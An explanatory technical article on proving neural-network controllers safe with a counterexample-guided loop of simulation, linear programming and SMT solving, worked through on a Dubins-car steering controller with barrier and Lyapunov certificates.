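# Proving learned controllers safe with a loop of simulation, SMT solving and counterexamples

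## Why neither simulation nor a solver is enough

Formal verification of learned controllers uses mathematical proof to show that a physical system stays safe, or settles where it should, while a machine-learned program controls it. The program is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical weights that training adjusts until the system behaves well in trials. Typical applications include self-driving cars, drones and some robots. Engineers test these controllers in simulation, which is good at finding failures but covers only the cases they run. One family of methods therefore pairs simulation with an automated solver. The simulations yield a candidate certificate, a function of the system's state that would prove safety or stability if it had certain properties. The solver checks those properties over every state in a chosen region. If it finds a state where a property fails,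 the next round of simulation starts from that state.

### One system out of two

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as position, heading and speed, that fixes everything relevant about it at one moment. The plant obeys a differential equation x' = f_p(x, u), where x' is the rate at which the state changes and u is the controller's command. Sensors deliver a measurement y = g(x), and the controller computes u = k(y) from it. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, substitute the measurement and the command into the plant's equation:

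x' = f_p(x, k(g(x))) = f(x)

The resulting closed loop has no inputs left, so the present state alone determines the motion. The network, whatever its size, is now part of the formula for f. Analysing the network by itself would not show whether the system is safe, since a sharp left turn can be correct in one state and disastrous in another. Tuncali and colleagues assume that the controller has no memory and that both parts of the loop are locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, the change in output is at most a constant multiple of the change in input. Under these assumptions, each starting state has exactly one future. A recurrent network, which has memory, fits the same scheme if its memory is counted as part of the state, but this makes the solver's task harder.

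A one-dimensional example can be checked by hand. The plant is x' = x + u, which drifts away from zero without control, and the controller is a single artificial neuron, u = −3 tanh(x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The closed loop is x' = x − 3 tanh(x). Near zero, the control input is stronger than the drift, so the state returns to zero. But the input never exceeds 3 in magnitude, so the drift is stronger far from zero. The two balance at about x = ±2.985, and the state diverges to infinity if it starts any further out.

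### What a finite number of runs leaves open

A simulator advances the state in small time steps and records the states it visits as a trace. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the one-neuron system settles from every start between −3 and 3, and runs 100 simulations from random starting states. The system escapes only from starts within 0.015 of either end, which make up about half of one per cent of the interval, so there is a 60 per cent chance that all 100 runs settle and the test misses the failure. A short simulation can also miss an escape, because a trace that starts at exactly 3 moves outward at a speed of only 0.015 at first and would appear to stand still.

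More samples would expose the fault in one dimension, but the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six, and it still has gaps between its points. A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it settles at its target. IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2010) describes plotting many simulated traces as one way to map this region for systems with two or three state variables, and recommends an analytical approach for larger systems.

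The US Navy lost a number of F/A-18 Hornets to an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf. Classical linear analysis, which approximates the dynamics near one operating point, had detected no problem with the original control laws, according to Packard, Topcu and colleagues in *Quantitative Local Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2009). *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) cites the same losses as an example of nonlinear effects that Monte Carlo simulations, which use randomly drawn conditions, can miss.

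Packard and colleagues note that a set of starting states does not lie inside the region of attraction if even one simulation from it diverges. If all the simulations converge, they call the answer "maybe yes" and say that a certificate would remove the doubt.

### Certificates

A certificate assigns a number to every state, and the proof rests on how that number changes as the system moves. For a function V the chain rule gives the rate of change:

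V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x)

Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of V's slopes in each coordinate, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. This rate is called the Lie derivative of V. Computing it at a state takes only that state and the formula for f, so there is no need to solve the differential equation, which for most nonlinear systems has no usable solution formula. Conditions on individual states can therefore support a claim about the system's whole future.

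For safety the function is a barrier certificate B, an idea that Tuncali and colleagues take from work by Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie in 2004. It satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Suppose a trace ran from an initial state to an unsafe one. B would change continuously along the trace from at most zero to above zero, so there would be a last moment when B equals zero, and B would stay positive for the rest of the trace. But B is decreasing at that moment, so it must be negative immediately afterwards. This contradiction shows that no such trace exists. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the trace, so the guarantee holds for unlimited time, which no simulation can establish.

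Suppose the one-neuron system has initial states |x| ≤ 2 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 4. The function B(x) = x² − 6.25 is at most −2.25 on the initial states and at least 9.75 on the unsafe ones. It equals zero at x = ±2.5, where its Lie derivative, 2x(x − 3 tanh(x)), is about −2.3, so all three conditions hold.

Proving stability requires a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along the system's motion. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares V to stored energy. A trace drawn on the surface of V runs downhill to the lowest point, which is the target. To guarantee this convergence, the decrease must be strict. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) requires only that V never increase, which guarantees that traces starting near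 the target stay near it, but not that they converge to it.

Most nonlinear systems settle only from some states, so a Lyapunov function usually works only in part of the space. In the example, V(x) = x² decreases between −2.985 and 2.985, except at zero, and increases outside that range. The solution is to use a level set, the set of states where V is at most some number ℓ. If that set is bounded and V decreases everywhere in it except at the target, every trace that starts inside stays inside and converges to the target. Any positive ℓ below about 8.9 works in the example.

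Level sets also turn a decreasing function V into a barrier B = V − ℓ. Subtracting the constant ℓ does not change the Lie derivative, so Tuncali and colleagues first look for a V that decreases throughout the region between the initial and unsafe states, and choose ℓ later. This is a stronger condition than a barrier certificate needs, since the third condition applies only on the boundary where B is zero, but it lets them search for V before they know where that boundary will be.

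### Asking for a bad state

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic is true for some values of its variables. The conditions on a certificate must hold for all states, so the verifier negates them. For the third barrier condition, the solver then checks whether there is a state x with B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x) · f(x) ≥ 0. If such a state exists, the solver returns one as a counterexample. If the answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), no such state exists, so the condition holds for every state.

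Two more queries check the other conditions. One looks for an initial state with B > 0, and the other looks for an unsafe state with B ≤ 0. If the solver returns "unsat" for all three queries, the proof is complete. Unlike a long run of passed tests, these results also cover the states between sample points, because the solver rules out whole regions by algebra or numerical bounds. Solvers that compute numerically do this only to within a small tolerance.

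A counterexample rules out the candidate barrier, but the controller may still be safe. Suppose the candidate for the one-neuron system were B(x) = x² − 9. At x = 3 this function is zero and its Lie derivative is about +0.09, so the solver would return x = 3 or x = −3. But the barrier at ±2.5 has already proved that the system is safe from every start between −2 and 2.

### Searching and checking as separate jobs

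The solver settles whether a given candidate V meets the conditions, but finding a candidate is harder. Ahmed and colleagues write the search as a single formula: there exists a V such that, for all x, the conditions hold. If V comes from a template, such as all quadratic polynomials with unknown coefficients, there are infinitely many choices of coefficients, and each must be checked on infinitely many states. Checking even one choice can be hard. Packard and colleagues note that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four or more ever becomes negative is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and that the corresponding question for a general class of functions is undecidable.

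Splitting the formula between a learner and a verifier makes it manageable. The learner searches for a V that meets the conditions at a finite list of states, and the verifier searches for a state at which that V fails. The learner's half is easy because the conditions at a fixed state are linear in the unknown coefficients. With the template V = a·x₁² + b·x₁x₂ + c·x₂², requiring V to be positive at the state (1, 2) means a + 2b + 4c > 0, and the condition on the Lie derivative gives a second linear inequality. Standard optimisers can handle large systems of these inequalities.

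The split also means the learner doesn't have to be exact, because soundness depends only on the verifier. A bad candidate adds another round but cannot produce a false proof. Ahmed and colleagues tried both a commercial optimiser with ordinary rounding errors and an exact solver as the learner.

### From program synthesis to control

This division of labour comes from software. In 2006, *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, described a synthesiser that completes a "sketch", a program with holes where the difficult constants belong. The programmer also supplies a specification of what the finished program must do. For example, if the line y = x · ?? must yield x + x for every input, the hole must be 2. In general, the synthesiser must find one filling that makes the program agree with its specification on every input. It uses two solvers for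 Boolean logic, one to propose fillings and the other to search for inputs on which the proposal fails. This method became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

The loop works when a few inputs are enough to determine the answer. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, calls this an empirical hypothesis: a small set of inputs covers the corner cases, and the loop finds this set automatically through failed checks. For a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesiser found more than a thousand 32-bit constants after 600 candidates. The hypothesis failed when the task was to fill in a lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers. Each input gave information about only one entry, so the loop needed as many rounds as there were inputs. When a program's inputs are bounded, their finite number at least limits the rounds needed in the worst case, but a physical system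 has a continuum of states, so this limit no longer applies.

Control theorists had meanwhile developed half of the same idea, starting from simulation. Topcu, Packard and Seiler (2008), in *Local stability analysis using simulations and sum-of-squares programming*, estimated regions of attraction for systems with polynomial dynamics. Searching directly for the best Lyapunov function is hard because unknowns multiply one another in the optimisation problem, so they used simulations to narrow the search. Any Lyapunov function V that certifies a set of starting states must be positive, decrease along the converging traces that start there and keep those traces inside its level set, while diverging traces must stay outside. Each simulated state therefore contributes linear inequalities on the coefficients of V. In a separate step, they checked the candidates that met every inequality using sum-of-squares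 optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials.

Packard and colleagues measured the certified region of an aircraft model with four state variables by the sum of the squares of those variables. A quadratic Lyapunov function certified all states up to 9.2, and one of degree four certified all states up to 15.8. A diverging simulation showed that the region could not extend to 17.0, so its true limit lies between 15.8 and 17.0.

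Two pieces were still missing for neural controllers. In the algorithm that Packard and colleagues set out, a failed check does not add a new simulation or constraint; the method draws many candidates and assesses each one. Sum-of-squares methods also require polynomial dynamics, and a network built from tanh functions is not a polynomial. An SMT solver that accepts such functions removes the second obstacle, and its counterexamples supply the missing feedback. Tuncali and colleagues, building on a 2014 method by Kapinski and others for Lyapunov analysis, combined the two to prove a neural steering controller safe, and Ahmed and colleagues applied CEGIS under that name to Lyapunov functions. For safety, the loop runs as follows:

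1. Simulate the closed loop from a number of starting states and record the traces.
2. Convert the traces into linear constraints on the template's coefficients, and solve them to obtain a candidate V.
3. Ask the SMT solver whether V fails to decrease at any state of the domain outside the initial set.
4. If the solver returns a counterexample, simulate from that state, add the resulting constraints and go back to step 2.
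5. If the solver returns "unsat", choose a level set size ℓ that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and confirm the separation with two further queries; when both return "unsat", B = V − ℓ is a barrier certificate.

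## The whole loop applied to a neural steering controller

Tuncali and colleagues tried the loop on a simulated car that a neural network steers along a path. They describe the study as a first attempt to verify a closed-loop model of this kind, and others followed its pattern. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) use the same car with nearly the same initial and unsafe states in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, and present their method as an improvement on this line of work. The closed loop has only two state variables, so a reader can check much of the reasoning by hand.

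### The car and its two errors

The plant is a Dubins car, a standard simplified vehicle that moves at constant speed and controls only how fast it turns. The model leaves out mass, tyres and steering delay. With position (x_v, y_v) and a heading θ_v measured clockwise from the y-axis, the car obeys

x_v' = s sin θ_v, y_v' = s cos θ_v, θ_v' = u

where s is the speed and the command u is the turn rate.

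Two numbers describe how well the car follows a straight path. The distance error d is its distance from the path, positive on the left. The angle error θ is the path's direction minus the car's heading, so it is positive when the car points to the left of the path. Tuncali and colleagues write the rate of change of d as a combination of sines and cosines of the path's direction and the angle error. The subtraction formula for sines reduces this to one term:

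d' = s sin θ

θ' = −u

The path's direction cancels out, so a proof for one straight path holds for every straight path. The distance travelled along the path also drops out, leaving two state variables instead of three. The network receives d and θ and returns u = k(d, θ), which closes the loop.

The proof covers only straight paths. On a curved path, the second equation would have an extra term because the path's direction would change as the car moved. At a corner between two straight segments, the angle error jumps, and the guarantee carries over only if the new errors are still inside the certified level set.

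### Training without regard to the proof

The network has one hidden layer of N neurons. Each hidden neuron computes tanh(w·d + v·θ + c) with its own weights w and v and constant c. The output neuron applies tanh to a weighted sum of the results, so u always lies between −1 and 1. The network has 4N + 1 adjustable numbers, or 41 for 10 neurons and 4,001 for 1,000.

Tuncali and colleagues trained the network with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an optimiser that needs only a score for each trial and no gradients. It draws a batch of parameter lists from a normal distribution, simulates the car with each list, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the lists that scored best. For a 10-neuron controller they used batches of 152 lists and at most 50 batches, or up to 7,600 simulated drives. The cost of a drive was

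J = Σ (100 d² + 100,000 θ² + 100 u²) + 1,000 r²

where the sum runs over the time steps and r is the distance between the car's final position and the end of the path. The weights punish a wrong heading heavily: an angle error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, costs as much as a distance error of 3.2.

The training path consisted of several straight segments. After training, the researchers watched the car on random paths, found its behaviour reasonable and froze the weights. The cost function had no term for unsafe states or for a certificate, so they had to prove safety for whatever controller the training produced.

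### The search for a decreasing function

The safety problem has three regions:

- The initial states have |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, which is about 0.196 radians or 11 degrees.
- The unsafe states lie outside the rectangle |d| ≤ 5, |θ| ≤ π/2 − ε, where ε is a small number. The car is then too far from the path or points almost at right angles to it, or worse.
- The domain, where the search for V takes place, is everything in between.

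The template is a quadratic function with three unknown coefficients:

V = p₁d² + 2p₂dθ + p₃θ²

Simulations from random states in the domain give linear inequalities that these coefficients must satisfy. Solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, gives values that satisfy them all. MATLAB computes the simulation traces with slightly different arithmetic from the SMT solver's, but the traces are used only to suggest candidates.

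The solver is dReal, a numerical SMT solver that accepts sines and tanh. It looks for a state x in the domain, outside the initial set, such that

∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ −10⁻⁶

If the answer is "unsat", V decreases faster than 10⁻⁶ per unit of time everywhere in the domain. This condition is slightly stricter than a barrier certificate requires, so the query could reject a valid candidate that decreases extremely slowly at some state.

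The query has to leave out the initial set because the gradient of any quadratic V of this form is zero at d = θ = 0. The Lie derivative is therefore zero there whatever the controller does, and the solver would always find a counterexample. Leaving out the initial set doesn't weaken the safety proof, because the barrier's boundary will lie outside it. But the proof then doesn't show that the car settles on the path, only that it keeps returning to the initial set and, in the long run, stays within the smallest level set that contains that set. For example, the first controller that Zhao and colleagues verified for this car kept it within the safety bounds but left it with a large distance error in simulation.

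If dReal does find a state, the loop simulates from there and solves the linear program again with the added constraints.

### Three rounds by hand

A controller with a single neuron, u = tanh(5d + 7θ), and a speed of 1 are enough to illustrate these rounds. For a general quadratic V, the Lie derivative is

V' = 2(p₁d + p₂θ) sin θ − 2(p₂d + p₃θ)u

Suppose the first candidate is V = d² + 10θ². It has no cross term, so its Lie derivative is zero wherever θ = 0, and the solver might return the state d = 3, θ = 0, in which the car is 3 units to the left of the path and parallel to it. In a simulation from this state, the car turns right. After 0.1 units of time it has hardly moved sideways, but θ is −0.1 and V has risen from 9 to about 9.07. Since u is almost exactly 1 at the counterexample, V' there equals −6p₂ for any choice of coefficients. The new constraint is therefore p₂ > 0, which eliminates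 the failed candidate and every other candidate without a positive cross term.

The next candidate might be V = d² + 2dθ + 10θ², which fails at d = −1.5, θ = 0.5, where V' is about +6. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, this state requires p₃ < 3.96. A third candidate, V = d² + 2dθ + 1.4θ², then passes. The command can be written as u = tanh(5(d + 1.4θ)), which always has the same sign as d + 1.4θ, so steering never increases V. The remaining term of V', 2(d + θ) sin θ, is positive in parts of the domain, but the steering term outweighs it there.

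### Three ways to stop without an answer

Tuncali and colleagues mark three points at which the procedure gives up:

- The linear program has no solution.
- The loop reaches its maximum number of rounds before any V passes the decrease query.
- A V passes, but the procedure reaches its maximum number of attempts before it finds a level set that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones.

None of these outcomes shows that the car is unsafe.

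### What the timings show

Tuncali and colleagues verified controllers of twelve sizes. They ran the procedure 30 times on each, with different random simulations at the start. The table gives averages over the 30 runs, with all times in seconds. The columns for the linear program and the decrease query give the time for a single execution.

| Hidden neurons | Total | Whole search for V | Other steps | Rounds | Decrease query | Linear program |
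|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 43 | 12 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 32 | 21 | 11 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 49 | 35 | 14 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 122 | 106 | 16 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 43 | 28 | 15 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 43 | 27 | 16 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 746 | 698 | 48 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 1.8 |
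| 500 | 643 | 536 | 107 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 1.9 |
| 700 | 76 | 41 | 35 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 153 | 74 | 79 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 2.0 |

The largest controller took about two and a half minutes, and the authors conclude that the method scales well with the number of neurons. The linear program never took more than 2 seconds on average, as expected, because it has three unknown coefficients regardless of the network's size.

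The solver's times are much less regular. A single decrease query took about 380 seconds on average with 300 and with 500 neurons, but 19 seconds with 700 and 50 seconds with 1,000. Tuncali and colleagues point to the heuristics that dReal uses to divide the domain into smaller pieces, which are usually fast but can be slow in bad cases. The table has only one controller per size, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of a particular set of weights. An engineer could not predict from these figures whether a query for a new 300-neuron controller would take seconds or minutes.

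Every row also has two state variables. A larger network makes the formula for f longer, but the solver still searches a two-dimensional rectangle. More state variables would add dimensions to the search, which such methods tend to handle poorly. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) write that certificate searches based on linear programming, sums of squares or SMT often need explicit models, restrictive dynamics or optimisation that scales poorly with dimension. They certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables using only queries to a simulator, but they rely on monotone dynamics, in which raising one state variable never lowers any state variable later. The steering loop is not monotone, because a car further to the left turns harder to the right, so a larger d leads to a smaller θ.

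A run that needs only one round has found no counterexample, and this happened in practically every run with 90, 700 and 1,000 neurons. Across the whole table, the average is about 1.6 rounds, or roughly two counterexamples for every three runs. The study is therefore good evidence that simulations can suggest a valid V for this car, but it tests the refinement step only lightly. The problem is also easy for the learner. Multiplying V by a positive constant makes no real difference, so the search has to find only two ratios between the three coefficients.

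### The second search

Once V passes the decrease query, the procedure must still find a level set size ℓ that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. For a positive quadratic V, the level set is an ellipse, and two formulas give the range of ℓ that works.

It helps to write V as xᵀPx, where x is the column of state variables and P is the symmetric matrix with p₁ and p₃ on its diagonal and p₂ in the other two places. The lower limit comes from the initial set. V curves upwards in every direction, so its largest value on a box occurs at a corner, and the ellipse contains the whole box if it contains the corners. Hence

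ℓ ≥ the largest value of V at a corner of the initial box

The upper limit comes from the unsafe set, which consists of four overlapping half-spaces: d beyond 5 on either side, and θ beyond π/2 − ε on either side. A half-space has the form aᵀx ≥ b, where a is a fixed list of numbers and b is positive. The smallest value of V in it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives (aᵀx)² ≤ (aᵀP⁻¹a)(xᵀPx). Since aᵀx is at least b, V is at least b²/(aᵀP⁻¹a), and some state on the edge of the half-space attains this value. The ellipse avoids the half-space exactly when

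ℓ < b²/(aᵀP⁻¹a)

For the car, this means the limits on distance require ℓ to be less than 25(p₁ − p₂²/p₃), and the limits on the angle require it to be less than about 2.467(p₃ − p₂²/p₁). The value 2.467 is (π/2)², ignoring the small ε.

If P is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 10), then V = d² + 10θ². At a corner of the initial box, V is 1 + 10 × 0.0386, or about 1.39. The distance limits require ℓ < 25 and the angle limits require ℓ < 24.7, so any ℓ between about 1.39 and 24.7 separates the two sets.

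With P = diag(1, 0.4), V is d² + 0.4θ². The corners of the initial box require ℓ to be at least 1.015, but the angle limit now requires it to be less than 0.987. No ℓ satisfies both, even if V decreases everywhere. The small coefficient on θ² stretches the ellipse in the θ direction, so an ellipse large enough to hold the initial box reaches an angle of 1.593 radians, just past the limit of 1.571 (a right angle).

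Both matrices illustrate the level-set step and are not results of the study. Neither would reach that step for this car, because without a cross term both would fail the decrease query at θ = 0.

The same failure can occur even after the search for V succeeds. The function V = d² + 2dθ + 1.4θ² decreases throughout the domain under the single-neuron controller, but containing the initial box requires ℓ ≥ 1.447 and avoiding the unsafe angles requires ℓ < 0.987. The cross term is part of the cause. A candidate needs a positive p₂ to decrease where θ = 0, but a positive p₂ also raises V at two corners of the initial box and lowers both upper limits on ℓ, which can leave no valid ℓ.

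### Why another ℓ may not help

If either of the two separation queries finds a state, Tuncali and colleagues propose choosing another ℓ by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. ℓ must increase if an initial state lies outside the ellipse and decrease if an unsafe state lies inside it. If both happen at the same ℓ, no other value can work for that V.

In their procedure a failed separation query nevertheless leads only to another ℓ and never back to the linear program. The run can therefore end inconclusively although a different V would have completed the proof. The single-neuron controller is a case in point. If the last coefficient of V rises from 1.4 to 1.8, V still decreases throughout the domain, and the limits become ℓ ≥ 1.462 and ℓ < 1.974. With ℓ = 1.7, the function

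B = d² + 2dθ + 1.8θ² − 1.7

is a barrier certificate, and the controller is safe. The linear program had no reason to prefer 1.8 to 1.4, because its constraints concerned only whether V was positive and decreasing.

### Searching for separation at the same time

Adding the separation requirement to the search for V fixes this. One way is to keep the linear program and treat ℓ as a fourth unknown. V must be at most ℓ at each corner of the initial box and greater than ℓ at each state in a list of sampled unsafe states. These conditions are all linear in the unknowns. When the solver finds an unsafe state inside the ellipse, the loop adds that state to the list, just as it adds constraints after a counterexample to the decrease condition.

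In the single-neuron example one such state is enough. At d = −π/2, θ = π/2, the function with 1.4 as its last coefficient has the value 0.987, which is lower than its value at the corner d = 1, θ = π/16. Requiring V to be higher at the unsafe state than at the corner gives, for p₁ = p₂ = 1,

2.467(p₃ − 1) > 1.393 + 0.0386p₃

or p₃ > 1.59. This excludes 1.4 and permits 1.8. For quadratic functions an entire half-space can also enter the search at once as a matrix inequality, which removes the need for sampled unsafe states but calls for a semidefinite program instead of a linear one.

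This combined search still fails if the template contains no certificate. But if no quadratic function can both decrease along the traces and separate the sampled states, the linear program has no solution, and the run stops before the SMT solver checks a V that has no usable level set.

Zhao and colleagues drop the separate ℓ. Their barrier B is a small neural network with 10 hidden neurons, which they train together with a 5-neuron controller. The training loss penalizes each sampled initial state where B is positive, each sampled unsafe state where B is not positive, and each sampled state near the boundary B = 0 where B fails to decrease. Training therefore places the boundary between the initial and unsafe sets while it adjusts the rest of the function. B has to decrease only in a narrow band around the boundary, so functions that the 2018 query would reject can qualify. On the car,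 training took 26 seconds on average over five runs, and the solver took 8 seconds to check the pair of networks that finally passed.

In *BarrierBench* (2025), the learner that proposes the certificate is a language model instead of an optimiser. The prompt contains the dynamics, both sets, the two separation conditions and the condition on the motion. For systems with control inputs, the model must supply a barrier and a controller together, with a specific number for every coefficient.

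## Building a candidate from simulation traces

The linear program in the steering study often proposed a function that passed the decrease query immediately. Tuncali and colleagues took the construction from *Simulation-guided Lyapunov Analysis for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, which Kapinski, Deshmukh, Sankaranarayanan and Aréchiga published in 2014. *Discovering Forward Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, by Kapinski and Deshmukh, gives a compact version for discrete-time systems, extending earlier work by Topcu and colleagues to dynamics that need not be polynomial.

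### From a trace to linear inequalities

The template is

V(x) = zᵀPz

where z is a list of monomials (products of powers of the state variables) and P is a symmetric matrix of unknown coefficients. With z = (x₁, x₂), this is the quadratic template of the steering study. Adding x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² to the list gives polynomials of degree up to four.

A simulation with step length h visits the states x(0), x(h), x(2h) and so on. Each pair of successive states adds two conditions:

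V(x(t)) > 0

V(x(t)) − V(x(t + h)) ≥ γ|x(t)|²

Here |x|² is the sum of the squares of the state variables, and the margin γ is positive. For a short step, the left side of the second condition is about −h times the Lie derivative, so the condition requires V to decrease along the motion. Checking it needs only the two simulated states, not the formula for f.

Both conditions are linear in P although V is nonlinear in x, because the simulation has already supplied x. Consider the closed loop

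x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂

in which both variables eventually shrink to zero, although x₂ can push x₁ away from zero first. From the state (0, 1), a step of 0.1 leads to about (0.181, 0.905). For the template V = p₁x₁² + 2p₂x₁x₂ + p₃x₂², the second condition becomes

0.181p₃ − 0.327p₂ − 0.033p₁ ≥ γ

which is linear in the three coefficients and in γ. A thousand simulated steps give a thousand such inequalities.

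Kapinski and Deshmukh try the method on a system in which one step takes x₁ to x₂/(1 + x₁²) and x₂ to 0.9x₁/(1 + x₂²). It moves the state (0, 1) to (1, 0), so V can decrease there only if p₃ is greater than p₁. This already rules out the squared distance from the target, which gives both variables the same coefficient. The system also moves (1, 0) to (0, 0.9), which requires p₁ > 0.81p₃. Together these two steps confine p₃/p₁ to the range between 1 and about 1.23. After 5.59 seconds the procedure returned

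V = 368x₁² − 72x₁x₂ + 396x₂²

in which the ratio is about 1.08.

### What the margin does

Linear-programming solvers accept ≥ but not >, so strict inequalities need a margin. Without one, the zero function would satisfy every condition with equality, and Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025) warn in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* that a solver will very likely return it.

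The factor |x|² makes the margin shrink at about the same rate as V's decrease per step. At a state ten times closer to the target, a quadratic V is a hundredth as large, and its decrease per step is roughly a hundredth as large too. No quadratic V could meet a constant margin arbitrarily close to the target. For templates of higher degree, Liu and Fitzsimmons replace |x|² with the smaller of two powers of |x|, whose exponents are the lowest and highest degrees in the polynomial.

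A value of γ means little by itself, because doubling every coefficient in P also doubles the decrease. Kapinski and Deshmukh treat γ as another unknown and maximise it. Their statement of the program omits a limit on the coefficients, without which γ can grow indefinitely. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) keep P between two fixed bounds in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, and note that this loses no generality because P can be rescaled.

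### What the samples leave open

The two-state system shows how much a handful of samples can settle. Let V = x₁² + cx₂², so that c is the only unknown. At the state (r, 1) the Lie derivative is

V' = −2(r² − 2r + c)

and a sample there requires c > 1 − (r − 1)². The right side is largest at r = 1, where it equals 1. Every state with x₂ ≠ 0 is a multiple of some (r, 1), and multiplying a state by a constant does not change the sign of V'. On the remaining axis, V' is negative for any c. V is therefore valid exactly when c > 1.

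Suppose the learner has only the samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an upper limit of 10 on c. At (1, 0), V is 1 and V' is −2 for any c, so this sample doesn't constrain c. At (0, 1), V is c and V' is −2c, so c must be positive. The samples therefore allow every value between 0 and 10. If the learner picks the middle value, 5, its first candidate is valid. The value 0.5 also satisfies the inequalities at both samples, but it makes V' equal to +1 at (1, 1), so that state is a counterexample.

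The inequalities are necessary because a valid V decreases at every state, including the sampled ones. If they have no solution, the template contains no certificate that meets the margin within the limits on the coefficients. The inequalities are not sufficient, because they cover only the sampled states. Chen and colleagues describe the set of solutions as an outer approximation of the set of valid matrices P. It contains every valid P, but a particular member is not guaranteed to be valid, even as the number of samples approaches infinity.

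A whole simulation from (0, 1) would have helped more than that state alone. At time t the ratio x₁/x₂ is 2t, so at t = 0.5 the trace passes through a multiple of (1, 1), where the requirement on c is strictest. With steps of 0.1 and no margin, the trace requires c > 0.987. This bound is slightly too weak, since comparing states 0.1 apart in time can miss a brief rise in V between them. The value c = 0.998 would pass every such comparison from every starting state, although V' is slightly positive at (1, 1). With a margin of γ = 0.002, the same trace requires c ≥ 1.009, which excludes such values.

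Margins and extra samples don't always help. Liu and Fitzsimmons give this example:

x₁' = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂, x₂' = −x₂³ − x₁⁶

The candidate is a quadratic V = c₀x₁² + c₁x₂² + c₂x₁x₂ that must be a Lyapunov function on the entire plane. The highest-degree terms in V' have degree seven, so they change sign when x becomes −x. These terms dominate far from the origin, so V' would be positive at some states unless they cancel, which requires c₀ = c₁ and c₂ = 0. The valid functions are therefore the positive multiples of x₁² + x₂², which lie on a single line in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that for any finite set of samples, some candidates with c₀ ≠ c₁ also meet the conditions at every sample. With c₁ = 1 and c₀ = 1.01, the state (10, 10) is a counterexample. With c₀ = 1.0001, V decreases at (10, 10), and a counterexample has to come from further out, such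 as (100, 100).

This difficulty disappears on a bounded domain, because V still decreases there even if the coefficients are slightly off the line. For the unbounded problem, Liu and Fitzsimmons derive the equalities by algebra and substitute them into the template before sampling. Their linear-programming loop found a Lyapunov function for four of seven test systems without this step and for all seven with it.

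### Why a linear program

Requiring P to be positive definite, which means that vᵀPv is positive for every nonzero list of numbers v, would guarantee the first condition, V > 0, at every state except the target. But this requirement is not linear in the coefficients. For the quadratic template in two variables, it amounts to p₁ > 0 and p₁p₃ > p₂², which multiplies unknowns together. A semidefinite program can handle it, but Kapinski and Deshmukh avoid that because it takes more computation than a linear program.

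They require V to be positive only at the sampled states, so a candidate can fail to be positive elsewhere. For example, x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + x₂² is positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but equals −1 at (1, −1). The later check must therefore cover positivity as well as the decrease. Chen and colleagues instead solve the semidefinite program in every round, so their verifier has to check only the decrease.

Liu and Fitzsimmons compared the linear program with an exact learner, the SMT solver Z3, on the reduced templates. They gave the linear program 3,000 initial samples and Z3 only 300 because Z3 was much slower. On four systems with two state variables, complete runs took about 0.1 seconds with the linear program and 1.4 to 1.5 seconds with Z3. On a system with three state variables, a complete run took 0.17 seconds with the linear program and 19 seconds with Z3. On systems with four and six state variables,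 only the linear program produced a Lyapunov function.

### The middle of the feasible set

The inequalities usually have many solutions, and the choice of solver affects which one becomes the candidate. The simplex method moves along the edges of the feasible set, the set of all solutions, and stops at a corner. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the set, kept away from the boundary by a penalty that grows near each constraint. If there is no objective to maximise, it ends near the analytic centre, the solution with the largest sum of the logarithms of the slacks, where a slack is the margin by which the solution satisfies an inequality.

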